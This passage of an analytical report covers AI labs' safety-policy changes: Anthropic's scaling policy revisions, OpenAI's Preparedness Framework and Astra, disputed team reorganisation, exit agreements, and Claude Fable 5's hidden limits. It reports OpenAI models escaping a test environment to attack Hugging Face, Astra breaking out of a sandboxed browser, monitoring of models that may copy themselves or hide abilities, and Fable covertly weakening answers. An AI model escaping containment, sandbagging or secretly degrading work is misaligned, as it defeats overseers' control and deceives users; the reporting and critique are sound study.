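Their comparison leaves out the possibility that Anthropic could have published Risk Reports and a roadmap while keeping the old commitment. Karnofsky considered this and rejected it, partly because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible sets of goals, and partly because fear of a forced pause would have distorted the reports. Whether that is convincing depends on how likely a pause was. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the commitment falsely reassured the public, and removing it made the policy more honest.

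Williams and Freund kept several concerns:

- Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk will cause less alarm than a broken commitment would have.
- Some people have lost trust in Anthropic's promises, and the company had failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding.
- Other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more in return.
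- Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.
- If the real problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. This seems to be their most useful criticism, because neither promise would have left Anthropic far behind. Competition can explain why the company dropped the pause, but not why it replaced the pause with so little.

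Even careful readers needed time to understand the document. On 17 March, Williams and Freund updated their article with more information about Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards at other companies.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic did not restore the commitment after the public criticism. On 2 April 2026 it issued version 3.1 and credited readers with noticing two unclear passages, one of them about pausing. Anthropic now stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A headline saying that Anthropic had restored its commitment would have been wrong, because the company had always been free to pause and still had no duty to.

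The other passage defined the threshold for automated research. The phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic chose the second meaning. In its example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic also added a separate test of whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

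On its website, Anthropic did not describe either update as a significant change in substance. In the policy's changelog, however, it acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". Someone who read only the website would have thought the changes slightly less substantial.

In version 3.2, of 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which made the process somewhat less dependent on the company's managers. In version 3.3, of 26 May, it redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover an AI that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team, but now the AI has to stand in for a kind of specialist of whom only a few hundred exist worldwide. The new threshold looks higher, although Anthropic said it better matched the danger it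 had in mind.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, restricted who inside the company sees unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with all regular-clearance staff, especially as the company grew. The change left employees who might want to challenge a report worse off than in February, but better off than under version 2.2, when most staff received only summaries with the highly sensitive parts removed. News coverage saying that Anthropic had started hiding its risk assessments from staff would have overstated the change, while coverage calling the new arrangement more open than in 2025 would have left out the July restriction.

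In the same version, Anthropic raised the threshold for automated research again. Progress now has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools did much of the work but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons, because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement.

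Both remaining commitments to delay, and the requirement for outside review, apply only to models that meet this definition of "highly capable." By raising the threshold, Anthropic postponed the point at which any of them would apply. Anthropic listed the change first in the July changelog and gave its reasons, but a reader would have to connect it with two other parts of the document to see its effect on pausing.

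Anthropic has kept to its own schedule. By April it had reached two of its roadmap goals, including launching ambitious research projects on security. It published its second Risk Report on 14 August, within six months of the first. Version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November 2026.

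## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the team reported disbanded

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a clause like one in Anthropic's policy that lets the company relax its requirements if competitors are careless. The clause drew press attention in April 2025. In August 2026 reporters wrote that a new OpenAI model had reached the framework's highest danger level, that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework, and that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and some versions of the other two stories claimed more than the company had announced.

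### The clause about rivals

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The framework covers only severe harm, which means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

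Clause 4.3 applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it acknowledges the change publicly
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

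Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one. That sentence overstates the framework's clause on rival releases, which concerns the level of safeguards and applies only when the rival lacks comparable ones. It also omits that the framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model whatever its rivals do, provided OpenAI considers its safeguards good enough. OpenAI released such a model, Astra, in September 2026 and justified the release by its own safeguards.

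Other coverage used OpenAI's own verb, "adjust". That word is closer to the text but rather mild, because the clause makes sense only as permission to lower the safeguards.

The conditions are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Being more protective than a developer with almost no safeguards is also easy. OpenAI could try to meet the first condition by arguing, as Anthropic has, that its own models would add little to the total risk.

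Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) had a neutral headline and began with changes that took effect immediately. OpenAI added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities, and it stopped testing specifically for persuasiveness, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for it. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other rules, such as its ban on political campaigning, would deal with it. Fortune also reported this change. Ending these tests probably mattered more in practice than the clause about rivals, which OpenAI does not appear to have used.

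Specialists had other complaints. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible, but noted that the framework mostly does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only specific dangers that OpenAI has already identified and can measure. Both criticisms apply whether or not a rival behaves badly, so they are more fundamental than the one in the headlines.

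### Astra and the word "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had performed well enough in early tests that the company "cannot rule out Critical capability level" in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

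*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026), the first report of the news, used the words "cannot rule out" in its opening sentence. It said that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) also used "cannot rule out" in its summary.

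By the next day, at least one report had dropped the uncertainty. *OpenAI Pauses Astra at ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (Park, 2026) said internal tests had found that Astra "crossed into" Critical capabilities. Its headline also made the pause sound complete, when OpenAI had stopped only some of the work. The byline calls Park a "Forkast mind", which presumably means an AI system. On 10 August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

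OpenAI's wording was still tentative on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold, but later stated that the company had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". A hurried reader could easily forget the "may" and remember this as a firm finding.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, accurately wrote that Astra "may have reached" the threshold. The site's description for search engines and link previews uses "neared" instead, which implies that the model was still below the threshold, but OpenAI did not yet know whether it was. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, kept "may have reached" in the equivalent description.

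OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

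Park's claim therefore came true about three weeks later, but it overstated the change when it appeared, because OpenAI had not finished testing. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI therefore had to act before it was certain, so the exaggeration made less difference to its duties.

A longer-lasting confusion concerned the term "critical risk". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk, much as Fortune had written of "critical risk" the year before. The threshold measures what a model can do, but OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The company released the model on 3 September with limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. Someone who reads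 "critical risk" may conclude that OpenAI released a model it considered unacceptably dangerous, when the question is whether the safeguards are as good as OpenAI believes.

### The Preparedness team

Between these announcements, on 17 August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had worked out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. The timing looked bad because OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a few weeks before the team's reported closure.

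Other outlets repeated the report the same day. Dent (2026) made clear in the headline, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, that the report was someone else's. The Hungarian outlet PCWPlus began its headline, *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, with "allegedly". Others, such as Miranda (2026) in *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA*, presented the closure as fact.

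Some headlines also misdescribed the team's job. In Brazil, *OpenAI desmancha equipe responsável por "conter" rebelião de IAs* (Fischer, 2026) described the team as one for "containing" an AI rebellion. In Ukraine, *OpenAI розформувала команду, яка рятувала світ від «злого» ШІ* (Дорошенко) called it the team that saved the world from "evil" AI, and the site ran versions of the story in six other languages. According to PCWPlus, the team studied systems that escape human control, but also cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation. Most of these involve people misusing a model.

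*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) appeared in The Next Web that evening, more than ten hours after Dent's article. The next afternoon the site added an update in which an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web also admitted, "We did not seek comment before publication, and should have done."

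The admission helps explain how the report spread. The Next Web had most of a working day to ask OpenAI whether the story was true, but relied on the Financial Times instead. Each retelling looked to readers like further confirmation, although The Next Web had added no reporting on the central claim. The Financial Times may well have been right, but a reader who saw the claim on several sites still had only one newspaper's evidence for it.

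As The Next Web points out, the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the update.

Whether OpenAI disbanded the team depends partly on what counts as a team. "Disbanded" may be fair if a team needs its own staff and a shared task, because the specialists now work in separate groups, but OpenAI's denial is correct if a common boss is enough. The company could have settled the matter by saying how many people still worked in the Preparedness team and who ran it, but its statement to The Next Web included neither detail. On the available evidence, a reorganisation did take place, but the story may have overstated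 it, particularly in versions that suggested nobody was doing the work any more.

OpenAI's reply weakens Constantin's claim in the original article that no single team now held "the whole picture", because Jain presumably does. Still, an executive who supervises three research leaders is not the same as a group that spends all its time comparing dangers across fields.

The Next Web corrected its article openly but incompletely. The title that appears when someone shares the link is now the neutral "OpenAI preparedness team: what changed, and what is disputed". However, the web address still contains "disbanded", and the full original text, including the statement that OpenAI "shut down" the team, remains below the update.

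It is harder to tell whether other outlets updated their stories. Miranda's article has a recorded last edit two seconds after publication, which suggests that nobody added the denial. But the recorded last edit to The Next Web's article is 17 August, the day before its update, so these timestamps are poor evidence. Early copies of Dent's article predate the denial, so they can't show whether Engadget updated it later. The Next Web is the only one of these outlets known to have published a correction.

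### The promised rewrite

OpenAI published its post about Astra and the pace of development on the same day as the denial. It announced there that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and release, and to reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they work in. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Reporters called this "rewriting", which is a reasonable summary, although it suggests that OpenAI had already begun work on a replacement text, and OpenAI did not say so in the post.

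Constantin also wrote that most of the framework dated from December 2023. That is hard to reconcile with version 2, in which OpenAI replaced the list of tracked dangers, dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and added the clause about rivals.

The post also described changes that OpenAI had already made. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

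OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". That overstates the share, because OpenAI's estimate did not cover all its computing power.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links its mention of the framework to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none is a new Preparedness Framework. One is an updated Model Spec, a separate document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

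The company has described its new practices in other places:

- The OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all internal use with tools, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.
- In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".
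- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, covers safeguards from research to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These measures look stricter than the published framework, but a company can drop a practice more quietly than a written rule, as with the terms of service. The Preparedness Framework also matters to regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

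In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so the revision was late by the company's own timetable. This delay is more significant than the headlines about a rewrite suggested. The Next Web's headline presented the revision as a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which was part of the reason, but omitted that OpenAI had already expected to revise the framework.

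The 2025 text also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI paused some training, continued other work under tighter controls, and later explained why it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient. It did not add a general standard for Critical models to the framework. Whether its posts satisfied the rule is debatable, and watchdogs have accused the company of breaking its framework.

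### Who oversees catastrophic risk

The first version of the framework, from 2023, formed a dedicated Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The main text of version 2 never names the Preparedness team and mentions only "our team", which develops or adopts the tests. OpenAI could therefore split up the Preparedness team without changing that text, and someone who tracked only changes to the document would have missed it. In this case the public depended on journalists with sources inside the company.

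The team also did not have the final say, since its work informed a decision that executives made. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. A headline about a team that "contained" dangerous AI gives the false impression that its closure removed the last barrier to a reckless release.

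The dispute made it public that this work reports to Jain, so outsiders can now direct questions to a particular person. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge. A more cautious story about a change in reporting lines might not have drawn any response.

In other ways the argument over "disbanded" drew attention away from oversight. After the company denied the word, the exchange was about whether a team existed, and more important matters remained unclear. The spokesperson did not name the three research leaders, and the statement did not make clear who combines their findings for the Safety Advisory Group or who is responsible for revising the framework.

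Jain's independence from the people who build the models is also unclear. A month earlier, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the previous head of safety. The August statement does not explain whether Jain has that combined job or reports to whoever does. Putting one executive in charge of both areas could give safety staff more influence over research, but it could also make that person responsible for finishing a model quickly and for deciding whether it is too dangerous to keep developing.

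The public learned slightly more from the dispute about who supervises the work, but almost nothing about who makes the decisions. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September give its conclusions about Astra but do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so readers cannot tell from them what the group recommended or whether any member objected to the release.

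## Two reversals after backlash: OpenAI's exit agreements and Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

OpenAI could dispute the word "disbanded" because reporters had no document showing what had happened to its Preparedness team. In two other cases, critics could quote the company's own text, and the company backed down within a week. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped hiding certain limits on its model Claude Fable 5 but kept the limits themselves, a distinction some headlines left unclear.

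### The papers OpenAI gave departing staff

On 17 May 2024, days after two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked people who left to promise never to criticise it. Those who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring without signing, estimated that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

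OpenAI answered Piper's account of what the agreement allowed by describing its own conduct. It told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated this on X the next day. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity, apologised for it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that the company had already spent about a month correcting the paperwork.

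OpenAI may well have been right that it had never taken back any equity, but its denial did not answer the complaint. The threat of losing equity could persuade people to sign even if OpenAI never carried it out.

Vox then obtained the exit papers and some of OpenAI's correspondence with former employees, and published parts of them on 22 May. Under a termination letter, staff had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and another executive had signed the letter. In two cases OpenAI had given people only seven days to sign the exit agreement, and it warned one former employee that not signing could affect their equity.

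Altman signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. Those papers gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' units or stop them from selling. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about this power, since chief executives sign many documents without studying every clause. But the papers do show that the power was part of the company's basic equity documents and not just a stray line in a form.

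OpenAI's power to block equity sales mattered almost as much as its power to cancel equity. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could turn their units into cash mainly at sales it organised. It could have kept its promise not to cancel anyone's equity and still made a critic's units hard to sell.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides, and removed the ban from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had to keep the company's information confidential. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also let former and current staff take part in share sales on the same terms.

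This was a reversal because OpenAI gave up a power it had written into contracts and used as a threat. In his first post, Altman had made the change sound more like an overdue correction to paperwork.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a limit on such terms to its safety framework. Also in July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators.

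Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law does not give people a general right to criticise a former employer in public, so the May 2024 release from OpenAI's non-disparagement terms still matters to those who signed them.

### A paragraph in the system card

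Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was then the company's most capable model available to the general public. Anthropic also published a 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the card about requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for a model's initial training, systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

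Fable would still answer these requests, but less well than it could. Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by changing the user's prompt, by making small adjustments to the model through extra training, or by using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the passage also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". That promise is hard to reconcile with deliberately weakening the answers.

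In early prototypes, the method led to repeated reasoning failures and to what Anthropic called "apparent distress" in the model, according to the company's revised *System Card* (2026). The company found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

Anthropic's launch announcement described other safeguards, which openly passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train another. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* listed the same three areas, so someone who read only the launch coverage could easily have missed the fourth area.

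The announcement also gave a misleading impression of how well Fable would perform. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the announcement as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Because the hidden limits didn't involve a switch either, sessions in which they reduced Fable's performance would have counted among those with full performance.

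A reader pasted the paragraph into *System Card*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, less than an hour after someone had posted the document. Unlike the rumours about Gmail or ChatGPT's medical advice, the argument that followed was about Anthropic's exact words.

### Two objections to the limits

One complaint was about secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune report, describes critics who thought a tool should either do what people ask or openly refuse. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, depended on such tools for work. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter, as it did for biology.

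The complaint is strong because people can't correct for a weakness they don't know about. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable might have abandoned a good idea, or blamed a mistake on the wrong part of an experiment. Even someone whose work had nothing to do with frontier models couldn't be sure the filter hadn't misjudged a request.

Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. He wanted the leading lab to stop using its own model for such work instead, while everyone else had access. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly.

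Some criticism went beyond what the text said. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked on X about Fable becoming "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project. The paragraph on hidden limits was about building frontier language models, not using AI in medicine. Anthropic did restrict biology requests, but openly.

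Anthropic said in the system card that it imposed the restriction because it was worried about speeding up AI development, and in particular about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the limits would hinder the people most willing to break those terms.

A spokesperson later gave Fortune a different emphasis, pointing both to the ban on competing models and to national security, including a wish to keep Claude from optimising chips made by foreign adversaries (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

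The safety argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers it holds back. If it is, slowing them while continuing its own research could reduce the danger; otherwise, the restriction mainly protects its lead. thezvi suspected mixed motives but considered the restriction legitimate either way, and thought hiding it was the serious mistake. Howard's objection was harder for Anthropic to answer, because making the limits visible would leave the company with the same advantage.

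### What changed, and what the headlines said

On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it said. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which had let Anthropic release Fable sooner and with few false positives. Anthropic warned that users might now see more harmless requests blocked.

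| | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Requests about developing frontier language models | The same |
| Response in Claude's apps | A weakened answer from Fable | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| Response to software connected directly to the model | A weakened answer from Fable | A refusal, unless the developer has set up a switch to another model |
| Notice | None | The name of the model that answered, or a reason for the refusal |

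Wired broke the news, and Willison (2026) reused its headline for a blog post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison welcomed the end of "the invisible aspect" but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic's statement supports that account, including the sentence Wired quoted about changing the safeguards "to make them visible".

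So Anthropic kept the limits but reversed its decision to hide them. Wired's headline was defensible, since secrecy had been part of the policy, but someone who read only the headline might have thought that Fable would now help anyone build a rival model. Goldman's headline was more precise because it specified "covert" limits, although it could also be read to mean that the limits were gone.

Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline described the change best, because it said Claude would now tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request. But it gave national security as the reason, which was only part of Anthropic's explanation. The article also wrongly said that Fable had originally switched such requests to a less capable model. The first system card had ruled that out, and Anthropic added the switch to Opus later, as part of the remedy.

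Smaller differences in wording also changed the story. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported as fact what Wired had said "could have" happened. Neither Fortune article identifies a researcher whose work had suffered, and the secrecy would have made such a case very hard to prove. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* understated what happened by saying that Anthropic "had planned" to weaken answers, when it had launched the model with the limits in place.

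The reversal made the limits visible, but it also changed how they work. A researcher now gets a labelled answer from Opus, or a refusal, instead of an answer of unknown quality from Fable. That is easier to work around, but the visible filter may catch more people.

Anthropic's record of the change is incomplete. On 11 June it revised the system card and listed the edited sections in a changelog, between corrections to spelling and figures. There it mentioned a new "safeguard that triggers fallback" but not that the old one was hidden. Someone who reads only the changelog would need a copy of the original passage, such as Willison's, to learn what the argument had been about.

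The restriction was still in place after the summer. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, still lists frontier model development among the blocked subjects. Its examples now include writing low-level code for "certain non-standard chips", which fits the national-security reason Anthropic gave in June.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that harmless machine-learning work can also set off the filter. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output, to deter people from testing the safeguards at scale. It says this category of refusal had a low rate of false positives as of September 2026. The guide explains the category only as a ban on developing competing models and does not mention the danger of faster AI progress, so it will not reassure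 people who suspected a commercial motive.

### Why both companies gave way

Both complaints were too precise for a flat denial, which had been the response to the Gmail and medical-advice rumours. OpenAI tried to answer the first Vox article by describing its conduct, but that became much harder once anyone could read the termination letter. Anthropic had itself published the disputed sentence.

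Precision also affected what the critics won. Anthropic introduced the visible filter Lambert had asked for, but it did not meet Howard's demand for a different distribution of power between the labs and everyone else. The precise demands were also easier to meet, however, so these two cases can't show whether precision or ease mattered more.

Both companies had reason to value their critics' opinions. OpenAI's critics were former employees who had received the exit agreements, and Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up a large sum to avoid signing. Current staff also had a stake, since they would face the same terms when they left. Anthropic's critics included researchers who used its models, a former employee, and safety experts who, as Goldman notes, usually side with the company. Only 0.03% of traffic was affected, so Anthropic probably worried more about its reputation among researchers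 than about lost sales. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month.

Anthropic did not reverse every part of the Fable release that upset customers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flagged a violation, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model for this reason. Microsoft is a far larger customer than any individual researcher, but Anthropic needed the stored data to run its new safety filters, so ending the storage would have been a larger concession than adding a notice.

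OpenAI gave up little money if it had never meant to cancel anyone's equity, but it lost leverage over people who knew its weaknesses. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other labs published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop using exit agreements like OpenAI's and to let staff raise concerns about risk publicly. Anthropic conceded less, because it kept both the restriction and its own use of the model. It accepted more false positives and a safeguard that people could test.

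Anthropic took about a day to announce its change, and OpenAI took six days after Vox's first article. This difference is weak evidence of which company listened better, because Anthropic could extend a visible safeguard it already had for biology and cybersecurity, while OpenAI had to release people from signed contracts. OpenAI's agreements had also gone longer without scrutiny because the people who signed had promised not to mention them.

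Neither response fully restored trust. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert praised Anthropic's quick change but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". Most users then had little chance to see the new notices, because the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July.

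## Military-use rules at OpenAI and Google

Critics of OpenAI's exit agreements and of Claude Fable 5's hidden limits could quote the words they objected to, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed down. Critics could also quote the old and new wording when OpenAI removed a ban on military use in January 2024 and when Google removed a pledge about weapons in February 2025, but neither company restored what it had deleted. OpenAI published only a few paragraphs of the agreement it signed with the Pentagon in early 2026, so critics had far less to read, yet it announced new wording within days.

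### The words OpenAI removed in 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy prohibited people from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military. Few people noticed until The Intercept reported the change two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

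That headline matched the policy text, as The Decoder's screenshots of both versions show. "Quietly" was also fair, since OpenAI's changelog described the update only as making the policies clearer. But the new rules still barred some military uses. An army could use ChatGPT for procurement paperwork but not to design a missile.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". OpenAI was in effect conceding that the old wording had hindered work it wanted to do.

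Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, thought the narrower wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as its product was not itself a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, saw a shift from a clear prohibition to "flexibility and compliance with the law". But the old ban may not have been very strong, since OpenAI was unwilling to say in 2023 whether it would enforce it.

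Most of the recorded criticism came from researchers like these, and OpenAI kept the new text. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

### Google's withdrawn pledge

Google's pledge grew out of an employee protest. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google abandoned the project, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google then published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It added that it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Fortune (2018)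 complained that it was unclear which weapons and norms the company meant.

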